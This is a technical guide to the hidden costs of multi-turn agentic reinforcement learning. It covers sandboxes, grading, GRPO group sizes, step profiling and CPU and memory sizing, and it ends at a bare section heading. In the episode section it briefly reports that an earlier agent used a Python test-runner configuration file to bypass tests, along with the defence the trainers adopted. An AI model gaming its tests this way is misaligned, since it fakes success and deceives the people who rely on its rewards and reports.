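# What multi-turn agentic reinforcement learning costs beyond GPU memory

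## The parts of an agentic training run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. Agentic reinforcement learning applies this method to tasks that a language model works on over several turns, such as repairing a fault in a code repository or operating a web browser. The model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. A typical attempt takes dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes), according to *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

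A training run makes thousands of these attempts, and throughout each one the model needs a computer to act on, with the right software installed. A planner who checks only that the model fits in GPU memory therefore leaves out processors, storage, networking, the software that connects them, and the hours expensive GPUs spend waiting for slow attempts to finish.

### One coding episode

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the creation of its environment to its reward. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a coding episode through a system at Amazon that created 3.1 million environments for 122 training runs in two weeks. Each task includes a written description of a fault, a code repository at a fixed version, a set of tests and a task image, which is a stored file system containing the code and the libraries it needs.

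When the episode begins, the system creates a sandbox from the task image. A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a container or a small virtual machine, where the model's commands run. The model runs outside it, on GPUs. The harness, a program such as Claude Code or OpenHands, prompts the model, passes its commands to the sandbox and returns the output. The training set-up in NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) allows up to 100 alternating model calls and commands per episode.

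The model might list the files, open one, run a test, read the error message and edit a line. It has to wait for each command's output before choosing the next command, so small delays add up over the episode. The sandbox must preserve its files and running processes while the model generates text.

The episode's working phase ends when the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. The training software then extracts a patch, the difference between the edited code and the original. It creates a second, clean sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The software deletes both sandboxes and sends the trainer the reward and the trajectory, which is the record of the episode's text, actions and observations.

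The second sandbox is needed because the model had administrator rights in the first and could have altered anything the tests rely on. A patch can still carry such changes into the second sandbox. Yan and colleagues report that one of their earlier agents used a configuration file for Python's test runner to bypass the tests, and their trainer now leaves such files out of the patch.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) writes a trajectory as a sequence (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T) of actions a and observations o over T turns, with a single reward at the end. The algorithm trains the model to produce only the action tokens. The observations, such as a long printout from a failed test, still enter the model's context and take GPU time to process.

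Different resources limit the three stages of an episode. According to Zhang and colleagues, disk and network traffic limit how quickly the sandbox is created, and the model's text generation speed limits how quickly the turns run. Grading takes from a few milliseconds to several minutes, depending on the tests. Faster GPUs therefore shorten only part of an episode.

### Generator and trainer

The GPUs in an agentic training run have two jobs, which *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) assigns to a generator and a trainer. The generator produces the model's side of each episode by inference, which means running the model without training it. The trainer uses the finished trajectories and their rewards to compute an update to the weights, then copies the new weights back to the generator. One pass around this loop is a training step, and the part in which the current model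 generates episodes is the rollout.

Most of the runs that Yan and colleagues measured used 16 GPUs, eight for each job. A smaller team can use the same GPUs for both jobs in turn. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a log of attempts to repeat six open-source training recipes, describes a run on four GPUs in which the inference software frees its GPU memory while the trainer works and reclaims it for the next rollout. In the simplest schedule, the trainer waits until every episode in the batch has finished. Asynchronous training updates the weights while some episodes are still running.

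### Learning from a group of attempts

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may have been easy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The older method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate the expected reward. Using the group's average instead saves a good deal of GPU memory, but it requires several episodes on every task.

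For a group of G episodes with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of episode i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that four episodes attempt one task and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The first episode gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens that the model wrote in the first episode more likely, and those in the other three less likely. Had two episodes passed, the advantages would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1.

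If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The run still had to set up four working sandboxes, generate the text of every attempt and grade all four.

How often this happens depends on the solve rate p, the chance that a single episode succeeds. If the episodes are independent, a group of G gives identical rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

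| Solve rate | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 2% or 98% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Larger groups help a lot with moderately hard tasks but little with tasks that the model almost never solves. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size and mention 64 for the difficult task of writing GPU code. But a larger group cannot make up for badly chosen tasks. In one of their runs, with groups of 16, the model solved an average of 55% of the problems in all 16 attempts, and the average reward stayed flat.

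A second reason to run many episodes is that GRPO, in its basic form, gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a successful episode also reinforces any useless commands in it. When an episode has a hundred commands and one reward, only comparison across many episodes can show which commands helped.

One remedy for wasted groups is to discard them and sample more. *DAPO* (2025) does this, filling each batch with tasks on which the model has both succeeded and failed. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method with one attempt per task, calculates that a task with solve rate p needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts at a solve rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and 50 at 2%. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the longest responses determine how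 long a synchronized batch takes anyway. In its own experiment, training reached the same score sooner with the filter. But that experiment was on mathematics, and in an agentic run each discarded attempt has also occupied a sandbox, so the filter can save time and still raise the cost.

### What single-turn training does not need

Much of the published experience with GRPO comes from mathematics problems, where each episode is a single response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the model put its final answer in a box, and a fixed rule checks it. *DAPO* simplifies the check further by rewording its problems so that every answer is an integer. The environment is a few lines of code that compare two numbers, with nothing to install, keep running or clean up.

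This makes very large batches practical. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 responses per rollout. A coding run of that size that graded each response in a clean sandbox would need two sandboxes per response, or 16,384 per step. NVIDIA reported in February 2026 that its preliminary coding experiments used 16 tasks with 32 episodes each, for a total of 512 episodes. The fastest step took around 20 minutes, compared with about seven for its other training environments. NVIDIA wanted to reach 256 tasks with 16 episodes each, and said the main obstacle was the speed of text generation.

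Some recipes start with the kind of training that takes fewer resources. For example, NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* puts a single-step stage before the full multi-turn one.

Multi-turn training can be quick, because its speed depends less on the number of turns than on what has to happen between them. In *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, the Search-R1 recipe trains a model to look up documents over several turns, but the search tool is a local program that needs no container, and the steps were quick. A customer-service recipe in the same log also ran its tools without a container, as far as the log shows, but each step took about 20 minutes because another language model, reached over a slow external connection, played the customer.

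### The running example and its bill

The following chapters use the same example, a run of 100 steps. In each step the model attempts 8 tasks 8 times each, which makes 64 episodes per step and 6,400 for the run. Each episode needs one sandbox for the attempt and another for grading, so the run creates at least 12,800 sandboxes. The sizes come from slime's *Coding-Agent RL*, a public recipe that uses a close relative of GRPO. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, all 8 attempts would receive the same reward for 43% of the tasks, and about 2,750 episodes would provide no training signal.

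The bill for such a run has six items:

- GPUs for the generator and the trainer, including the hours in which they wait.
- Processors and memory for the sandboxes. Yan and colleagues normally reserve 2 virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory for each.
- Storage for the task images, and the network traffic that delivers them to the machines. One recipe in *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* had 293 tasks and about 500 GB of images.
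- Grading, which takes a second sandbox and the running time of the tests.
- Coordination software, which creates and deletes sandboxes, connects them to the harness and hands finished trajectories to the trainer. Several such programs are free, but someone has to adapt them to the cluster and the tasks.
- Staff time.

The direct charge for sandboxes can be small. Yan and colleagues estimate it at 1.7 to 4.0% of the GPU cost in three of their production campaigns, at list prices. That estimate covers processors and memory, but not the GPU hours lost when a sandbox is late or broken, or the salaries of the people who keep the system working.

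Staff time is the hardest item to quantify. Zhang and colleagues write that the rollout infrastructure often takes more engineering effort than the training algorithm, although they are presenting software meant to reduce that effort. The reproduction log supports this. Of its six recipes, two gave a clear improvement without serious trouble, and two more showed some learning before a crash or very slow steps cut the work short. The team gave up on a recipe called Polar after repeated infrastructure faults, including stuck agents that the software failed to detect. It never started the slime recipe because it lacked a sandbox service and prepared training data. Chen and colleagues still lost many runs to sandbox failures, even with help from the developers of the tools they used. Some failures happened because leftover sandboxes had used up the quota or an account had run out of credit, and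 the errors usually appeared late in the run.

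## Finding where a training step spends its time

The total length of a step is little help in deciding what to buy. NVIDIA's fastest coding step took around 20 minutes, compared with about seven for its other environments. The 20 minutes covered both the rollout and the weight update for 512 episodes, but NVIDIA doesn't break this down. It also doesn't give the batch size for the seven-minute steps. If those used its production batch of up to 4,096 episodes, coding took about 23 times as long per episode, rather than three times.

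The extra time could have gone to generating text, starting sandboxes, running commands or grading, and each has a different remedy. A team can find out where the time went by timing a few dozen steps on a small set-up before it spends money on infrastructure.

### What to record

Each episode needs an identifier, the name of its task group and the version of the weights that produced it. The harness and the sandbox software then log the time of these events:

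- the request for a sandbox, and the first command that runs in it
- the start and end of each model call, with the number of tokens read and written
- the start and end of each command
- the request for the grading sandbox, and the start and end of the tests
- the arrival of the reward at the trainer

The trainer logs when it begins to wait for data, when it has a full batch, when the weight update starts and ends, and when the generator has the new weights. The log should also include the generator's waits, which can happen, for example, when the queue of finished episodes is full.

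Sandbox startup time should be measured from the request. Yan and colleagues limit how fast they create sandboxes to avoid overloading their cluster. When they requested 1,000 at once and created 10 per second, the median wait for a usable sandbox was 56 seconds, and the median time in the queue was 50 seconds. A timer that started when the cluster began creating the sandbox would have missed most of the delay. Each retry should also be linked to the attempt it replaces, or the log will omit the time lost to the failure.

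A model call has two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the input, which in a long episode includes all the earlier turns. In decoding, it generates the output one token at a time. Computing speed mainly limits prefill and memory bandwidth mainly limits decoding, so it helps to log the time spent in each phase separately.

GPU use should go in the same log. In the customer-service recipe in *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, the weight update took only about 4 of the 20 minutes in a step. The generator GPUs were at nearly 0% use during the rollout because the episodes were waiting for the simulated customer, but the timing alone would have suggested adding more of these GPUs. The team let all 256 episodes run at once, yet the median number active at any moment was 2, with bursts of about 190, because the episodes had become synchronized, waiting for the customer and then calling the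 model together.

### Summed time and the critical path

Summing each phase's time across all the episodes in such a log can point to the wrong remedy, because the episodes run in parallel and the trainer may be waiting for only one of them.

Suppose all 64 episodes in a step of the running example start together, and the trainer waits for the last one to finish. An ordinary episode takes 6 minutes: half a minute to start the sandbox, 4 minutes of model calls, 1 minute of commands and half a minute of grading. One episode's sandbox takes 8.5 minutes to start, so that episode finishes after 14 minutes.

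| Phase | Sum over 64 episodes | Share of sum | Slowest episode | Share of rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | 40 min | 10% | 8.5 min | 61% |
| Model calls | 256 min | 65% | 4 min | 29% |
| Commands | 64 min | 16% | 1 min | 7% |
| Grading | 32 min | 8% | 0.5 min | 4% |

Fixing the one slow start would shorten the rollout by 8 minutes. Halving the time of every model call would shorten it by only 2, although the summed times make faster generation look like the bigger improvement. The slowest episode is the critical path here, the chain of events that determined when the rollout could end. Summed time is still the right measure for anything billed by use, such as sandbox hours.

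Asynchronous training makes the critical path harder to find, because the trainer takes a batch as soon as enough groups are ready and the other episodes carry on. Yan and colleagues traced it backwards:

1. Take a period in which the trainer was waiting for data.
2. Find the group of episodes that completed the batch and so ended the wait.
3. Find the episode in that group that finished last.
4. Go back through that episode's phases, including any failed attempts before it, and count only the time that falls within the wait.

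The log also has to record which groups the trainer rejected. If the trainer discards a finished group because its rewards are identical, it keeps waiting until another group is ready.

### A coding run with and without failures

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026), which describes a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, has one of the few published breakdowns of the time spent in a training step on coding tasks. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 32 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public code repositories, and each batch had 128 episodes.

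Five steps without failures took an average of 366 seconds each. Generation accounted for 54% of that time (about 197 seconds), the training phase for 23% (84 seconds) and environment start for 15% (53 seconds). The remaining 8 or 9% went to running commands, computing rewards and other overheads. Even if generation had taken no time, the average step would have lasted nearly three minutes.

Five other steps, in which some environments failed to start in time, took 513 seconds on average. Gao and colleagues write that environment start took 78% of rollout time in these steps, but their chart's caption refers to a whole training step, and segments of 78.2% and 21.8% fill the bar. Environment start was the largest part of the step under either reading. It took about 401 seconds if the percentages apply to the whole step, or about 335 seconds if they apply to the rollout alone and training took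 as long as usual.

Neither reading leaves enough time for the 197 seconds of generation in a normal step. Some episodes were presumably generating text while others were still waiting for their environments, and the chart shows that overlap as environment start. If so, the 78% is closer to a share of the critical path than a share of the work done.

Failures of this kind occurred about once in ten steps in the company's production runs. At that rate, the extra 148 seconds per failing step add about 15 seconds to the average step, or 4%. In *ROLLART*, the first version of the paper, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded from the same measurements that managing environments was "the paramount challenge". The 2026 version makes the more modest claim that a training system must handle generation, training, environments and rewards together. The 4% fits the later claim better, but the profile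 covers only ten steps of one small model, and a single environment start in production could take hundreds of seconds.

### What the trainer waited for at Amazon

The traces from Yan and colleagues cover far more steps and follow the critical path. In three of their production campaigns, the trainer spent 78%, 74% and 65% of its time waiting for data. They traced the waits in the first of these campaigns and in three controlled experiments, 3,734 steps in total. All the runs were asynchronous and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

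Starting the sandbox in which the model works accounted for at most 0.9% of step time on the critical path. Grading took much more:

| Runs | Waiting for a grading sandbox | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Production campaign, up to two test suites per patch | 6.8% | 37.9% |
| Same campaign, runs that repeated tests before the update | 11.8% | 56.5% |
| Experiments, new sandbox for each grading | 4.5–6.0% | 7.8–8.4% |
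| Experiments, sandboxes started in advance | 1.0–2.0% | 8.2–10.0% |
| Experiment, advance sandboxes limited to 32 | 13.3% | 7.6% |

The number of test suites affected step time more than anything the team did to the sandboxes. Running a second suite, or repeating the tests just before the weight update, is a decision about how far to trust the reward, but in these runs it also added more time than any other infrastructure decision. The reported share of step time spent on tests is probably too low in some of the experiments, because almost half of the 3,734 steps lacked a record of when the trainer selected each group. The team estimated test time for those steps with a method that understated it by 18 to 34% when they checked it.

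The remedy in the last row made things worse. The team kept a pool of sandboxes ready for grading, but limited its size and refilled it slowly. About half the gradings waited for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds, and the share of step time lost to waiting rose from 4.5% to 13.3%.

A delay's share of the critical path also does not predict how much time fixing it will save, because the trainer may then have to wait for a different episode. In another experiment, an ample pool of grading sandboxes cut the median wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, and the wait's share of step time from 6% to 2%. Steps after the first were on average 9 seconds shorter, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Removing 4% of a normal step, which took about 161 seconds, would save about 6 seconds, and with only three pairs of runs the experiment could not reliably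 detect a change of less than 39 seconds.

In that experiment's runs without the pool, 41% of steps had no wait for data. For a quarter of the time in those runs, the generator could not pass on its episodes because the queue was full. Faster sandboxes cannot shorten a step while the trainer is the bottleneck.

### Why published shares for generation differ

In the first version of their paper, Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generation took more than 80% of run time, and contrast them with their own figure of 54%. Other figures range from under half to over 90%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what each author counts.

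*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that the whole rollout, including the time that environments take, accounts for more than 70% of step time. The measurements cover five steps each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on game-like tasks, with 16 H800 GPUs. Counted the same way, the figure for *RollArt* rises from the headline 54% to about 77%, since only 23% of step time went to training. The two profiles therefore agree fairly well.

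The highest figure comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose agents read web pages and search results. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the rollout took over 90% of the step's time, and most of the rollout was model inference.

| Run | What the share includes | Share of step |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks, 7B model (*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*) | whole rollout | about 45% |
| Coding, 8B model (*RollArt*) | generation only | 54% |
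| The same coding steps | everything except training | about 77% |
| Games, 8B and 32B models (*ROSE*) | whole rollout | over 70% |
| Customer service, 4B model (*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*) | whole rollout | about 80% |
| Web search, 128,000-token context (Yang and colleagues) | whole rollout | over 90% |

Real differences remain even with the same definitions, and one is the length of the text. Yang and colleagues found that the rollout's share grew with the context window, because decoding slowed while tool-call time stayed fairly flat.

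Model size also matters. In a separate test of *RollArt* on coding tasks, a rollout took 741 seconds with Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token, and 327 seconds with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion. The sandbox work was similar, so most of the difference must come from the model. Sandbox delays that are a small part of a step with a large model can take up most of a step with a small one, which a small lab is likely to train.

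The task determines how much of the rollout is spent generating text. In the customer-service recipe, the rollout took 80% of the step, but the GPUs generated text for very little of that time. The training algorithm affects how long the update takes. The terminal recipe used proximal policy optimization, whose second model lengthened the update, and its rollout took only 45% of the step.

A planner cannot safely apply any of these percentages to a different training run and has to profile the planned model, tasks, context length and algorithm together. The test can use fewer episodes than the full run.

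### From a profile to a first remedy

The table starts from the phase that takes the most time on the critical path.

| Main finding in the profile | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes start slowly in most steps | Copy the task images to the machines before the run |
| Sandboxes start slowly in a few steps | Set a time limit for starting, then retry |
| Model calls, mostly prefill | Turn on prefix caching, then add generator GPUs |
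| Model calls, mostly decoding | Use GPUs with more memory bandwidth, or limit output length |
| Commands, with the generator's GPUs idle | Give the sandboxes more processor time or faster disks |
| An outside service, with the generator's GPUs idle | Replace it with a faster or local one |
| Running tests | Remove repeated suites, or run suites in parallel |
| Trainer waits while the generator is busy | Move GPUs from the trainer to the generator |
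| Generator waits because the queue is full | Move GPUs from the generator to the trainer |

Prefix caching stores the results of processing earlier turns, so each new model call processes only the new text. In the *ROSE* measurements, input made up 77% of all tokens for the 8B model and 86% for the 32B model, and caching raised rollout throughput by up to 3.4 times when GPUs were scarce. Adding GPUs helped less and cost much more, cutting the 8B model's rollout from 607 seconds to 435.

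The balance of prefill and decoding also affects which GPU to rent. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s, which compute faster, with six H20s, which have more memory bandwidth. The two sets cost about the same. On a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s finished the rollout in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns and long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79% of the H800s' time.

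A very short profile can miss the slowest events. If one step in ten has an environment failure, and failures are independent, five timed steps have a 59% chance of containing none. It takes about 30 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In a run of 100 steps, it makes more sense to leave the timers on throughout and compare the critical path before and after every infrastructure change.

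## Sizing processors and memory for the sandboxes

When a profile shows slow commands and idle generator GPUs, the sandboxes may be short of processor time. A planner has to decide how many machines to rent for them before the first training step. That number depends on how many sandboxes exist at once, how much processor capacity and memory each one requests, and how much one machine has.

### Counting machines

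Let E be the largest number of episode sandboxes open at once and G the largest number of grading sandboxes. If each sandbox requests c virtual processors (vCPUs) and m GiB of memory, and a machine has C vCPUs and M GiB to spare for sandboxes, then

sandboxes per machine = min(⌊C / c⌋, ⌊M / m⌋)

machines = ⌈(E + G) / sandboxes per machine⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. A vCPU is usually one of the two hardware threads in a physical core.

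E can be larger than the batch. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues usually updated the weights from 32 episodes at a time but kept 128 in progress. G depends on when the trainer deletes the episode's own sandbox. The trainer in Amazon's production campaigns deleted it before grading, but the current trainer keeps it until grading ends, so an episode can hold two sandboxes at once, or three if two test suites run at the same time. Sandboxes started in advance count too, because each reserves its full request while it waits.

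The number of sandboxes a machine can hold depends on whichever resource runs out first. Some of Amazon's machines have 96 vCPUs and 192 GiB of memory. At 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB per sandbox, such a machine has enough vCPUs for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. (Plain division gives 48 and 24, but the machine's own software presumably needs the rest.) With 21 sandboxes, more than half of the vCPUs are still unreserved.

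The mismatch arises because the team requested 4 GiB of memory per vCPU for each sandbox, and the machine has only 2 GiB per vCPU. Amazon's cluster also has machines with 96 vCPUs and 384 GiB, which would run out of vCPUs and memory at nearly the same number of sandboxes. Requesting less memory per sandbox also helps. In a later test run the team requested 4 GiB per sandbox, and the first machine would hold about 42 sandboxes of that size.

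The formula also assumes that the run can use every machine counted. Nine jobs at Amazon got stuck because their settings limited them to 115 machines that other jobs had already filled, although the cluster had room elsewhere.

### NVIDIA's one-core estimate

NVIDIA estimated in February 2026 that each coding episode needs about one core. Its preliminary batch of 512 episodes therefore needed 512 cores, or 32 on each of 16 GPU machines. One core is usually two vCPUs, so the estimate is about the same as Amazon's request. The sandboxes ran on the GPU machines' own processors, so the team needed no separate machines.

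NVIDIA expected this to change within months. More complex tasks, especially those that involve both images and text, would need more processor time, and the sandboxes might eventually no longer fit on the GPU machines. A larger batch could have the same effect. By the one-core rule, NVIDIA's target of 4,096 episodes would need 4,096 cores, or 256 on each of 16 machines, which is more than most GPU servers have.

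### What sandboxes actually use

NVIDIA's figure is a rough estimate of need, and measured use is much lower. In a sample of 198 sandboxes at Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that average processor use was 10.5% of the amount requested and average memory use was 1.9%. If every sandbox had requested the standard 8 GiB, average memory use would be about 160 MiB per sandbox. The sample is tiny compared with the 3.1 million sandboxes in the production campaigns, and it mixes the work of several users.

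Two other sets of measurements support the same conclusion. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs the sandboxes for DeepSeek's training and evaluation. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports processor and memory use, recorded every second, for 144 coding tasks run without resource limits.

| Measurements | Average processor use | Memory use |
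|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 198 sandboxes | 10.5% of the request | 1.9% of the request on average |
| Huang and colleagues, one week of production | at most 5% of the request in about 90% of sandboxes | often below the request |
| Zheng and colleagues, 144 coding tasks | 8% or 13% of one core, depending on the model | about 185 MB between bursts, with peaks of up to 4 GB |

The percentages in the first two rows depend on how much each team requested, so they don't show that DeepSeek's sandboxes do less work than Amazon's.

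Processor use is low because each sandbox sits idle while the model generates text. In traces from two of Amazon's campaigns, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting this way. Faster generation would shorten the waits and raise average processor use, so a team that adds generator GPUs should recheck the sizing of its sandbox machines.

Another reason average memory use is low relative to the amount requested is that requests have to cover short bursts. In the most extreme task Zheng and colleagues measured, which involved a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. The bursts typically lasted one or two seconds and came mostly from programs the model started, especially test suites. Version-control commands needed only about 13 MB on average.

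### Requests and limits

Container software accepts two settings for each resource. The request is the amount the machine sets aside for a sandbox, and the limit is the most the sandbox may use. A sandbox that reaches its processor limit slows down, but if it exceeds its memory limit, the operating system kills one of its processes or the whole sandbox.

A memory limit near average use would cause many episodes to fail, but Zheng and colleagues calculate that reserving enough for the peak wastes over 90% of the memory. Setting the memory request below the limit reduces this conflict, although Amazon's team sets them equal.

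Tasks can fail through infrastructure errors when a sandbox's resource request and limit are equal and too small. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended processor and memory sizes, using the same model and harness throughout. With the request and limit both at the recommended size, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended size and to 0.5% with no limit.

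The model's score stayed about the same as the sandbox grew to three times the recommended size, since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points, while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible in smaller sandboxes. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. In training, such a limit would reward methods that use less memory, whether or not the team wanted that.

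Repairing code repositories is less sensitive to memory. When Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems with up to five times the usual memory, the score rose by 1.54 points.

Terminal-Bench chose the sizes for its version 4.0 by running the tasks with a lot of headroom and then picking settings that did not affect the results. A training team can do the same with its own tasks, but it should run each one several times because the model may approach it differently each time. In *AgentCgroup*, three runs of one task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced entirely different solutions. The number of turns also did not predict peak memory.

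Peak memory also varies across tasks, from 197 MB to 4 GB in the same measurements, so giving every task the same amount wastes memory on most of them. Amazon's team kept 8 GiB as the standard and gave 16 GiB to a few memory-heavy repositories.

### Overcommitting

Overcommitting means placing more sandboxes on a machine than their combined resource requests would allow, because most are idle at any moment. DeepSeek does this on a very large scale, but Amazon's team does not.

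One unit of DSec has nearly 160 machines with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory, and has held about 380,000 sandboxes at once. That is roughly 13 sandboxes per core, with about 0.7 GB of memory each. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers on one machine, or with 800 microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. On the day they sampled, one machine peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. Software on each machine checks its available capacity before accepting a sandbox, and if there isn't enough, the platform tries another machine. When use of DeepSeek's own machines passes 80%, some new sandboxes go to rented cloud machines.

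The saving depends on sandboxes being busy at different times. Suppose each of the 64 episodes in the running example runs commands 26% of the time, the highest share consistent with the Amazon traces, and that the episodes are independent. More than 28 episodes would then be running commands at once less than 0.1% of the time, so 56 of the 128 requested vCPUs would nearly always be enough.

Real episodes are not independent. They start together, and *AgentCgroup* found that memory peaked on average about 65% of the way through a task, so the episodes in a batch may well reach their test runs at about the same time. GRPO makes this worse because it runs several episodes of each task. In the running example it runs eight, so one repository with a heavy test suite means eight heavy sandboxes.

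#### Memory that stays occupied

An idle sandbox frees its processor immediately, but its files and running programs stay in memory. At DeepSeek, the median container lasts 17 minutes and the longest-lived 1% last more than three hours. MicroVMs waste more memory than containers because the virtual machine and its host can each keep a copy of the same file data, and the virtual machine does not return memory it has stopped using.

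Huang and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem on a real training workload. Letting the microVMs on a machine share one copy of file data cut peak memory use by 40.2% but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. The other remedy, which finds file data that no program has touched for some time and returns that memory to the host, barely changed the peak but cut memory use summed over time by 21.2%. Using both gave the lowest memory use overall. The peak matters more for sizing, because a machine that runs out of memory even for one second can lose sandboxes.

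#### Test runs that slow each other down

When too many commands run together, each takes longer. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared full reservation with overcommitting on a 64-core machine. On scientific computing tasks, processor use averaged 23% over six hours with full reservation. A simple overcommitting rule admitted all the sandboxes within the first hour, and processor use stayed at 100% for the next hour.

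Slower commands matter most when the reward depends on measured running times, as in AlgoTune, a set of tasks in which the model makes an algorithm faster. Li and colleagues scored identical solutions to 32 of these tasks under different conditions. Overcommitting changed the rewards by an average of +77%, with a standard deviation of 278%. Repeating the measurement with full reservation changed them by only +1%, with a standard deviation of 5%. A training algorithm would have treated most of that difference as a difference in code quality.

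Pass-or-fail tests are less exposed, but they have time limits, which Amazon sets at 1,800 seconds. A test suite that normally takes 16 minutes would exceed that limit with half its usual processor time, and a correct patch would receive a reward of 0 unless the trainer detected the cause.

DeepSeek's remedy is to protect tasks with strict time budgets. In its test, a chess program took 45.2% longer per step when background work occupied half of the machine's capacity. Giving the background work a lower priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because two programs can still share the two hardware threads of one core. Also keeping unrelated background work off the second thread reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. The remaining slowdown came mainly from lower clock speeds and competition for memory bandwidth and cache.

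*TideSand* instead holds back the model's reply until the machine has enough free processor capacity to run the command in it. To the agent, this looks like slower text generation, and the command then runs at normal speed. The full system, which also moves idle memory to disk and sometimes rolls a sandbox back, completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservation. It changed the AlgoTune rewards by an average of −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%.

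Delaying commands alone came close to matching the full system on AlgoTune, though it somewhat reduced throughput. A small team can get part of this benefit with a queue that limits how many test suites run at once. The queue adds waiting time to grading, which was already the largest sandbox-related delay in Amazon's traces, so the limit shouldn't be lower than the machine requires.

### The running example on one server

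With 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB per sandbox, the 64 episodes in a step need the following:

| | vCPUs | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Request for 64 episode sandboxes | 128 | 512 GiB |
| Request with 64 grading sandboxes as well | 256 | 1,024 GiB |
| Probable average use of 64 sandboxes, at Amazon's measured rates | about 13 | about 10 GiB |
| 64 sandboxes, all at a 4 GB memory peak | up to 128 | about 240 GiB |

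Cloud servers with eight GPUs commonly have 192 vCPUs and 2 TiB of memory. Suppose the team keeps 32 vCPUs and half of the memory for the training software. The remaining 160 vCPUs are enough for 80 sandboxes, and the remaining 1,024 GiB of memory is enough for 128. The server can therefore run 80 sandboxes, which covers all 64 episodes and leaves 16 for grading.

If all 64 episodes finish together and the trainer keeps their sandboxes during grading, each episode has two sandboxes, for a total of 128, and processors are the scarce resource. Overcommitting processors carries little risk because an episode's first sandbox runs no commands while the tests run in the second. With one test suite per patch and no programs left running in the background, at most 64 sandboxes are busy at once, and they can use at most 128 vCPUs. The team can therefore request 1 vCPU per sandbox, leave the limit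 at 2, and reserve the full 8 GiB of memory for each.

So the running example fits on one server of this size, even at its busiest moment. The sandboxes still share memory bandwidth with the inference software, so it makes sense to compare the generator's speed with and without the sandboxes running.

A team that rents half of such a server gets four GPUs and 96 vCPUs, which is not enough for even the first row of the table. Average use would still fit easily, but the team would have to overcommit and limit the number of simultaneous test runs. The team could instead run the sandboxes on separate machines without GPUs. If every sandbox received its full request, the 64 episodes would need four of Amazon's 192 GiB machines, or seven with the grading sandboxes included. Sandboxes are cheap enough compared with GPUs that renting these machines may cost less than the staff time needed to make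 overcommitting safe.

### Compilers, browsers and desktops

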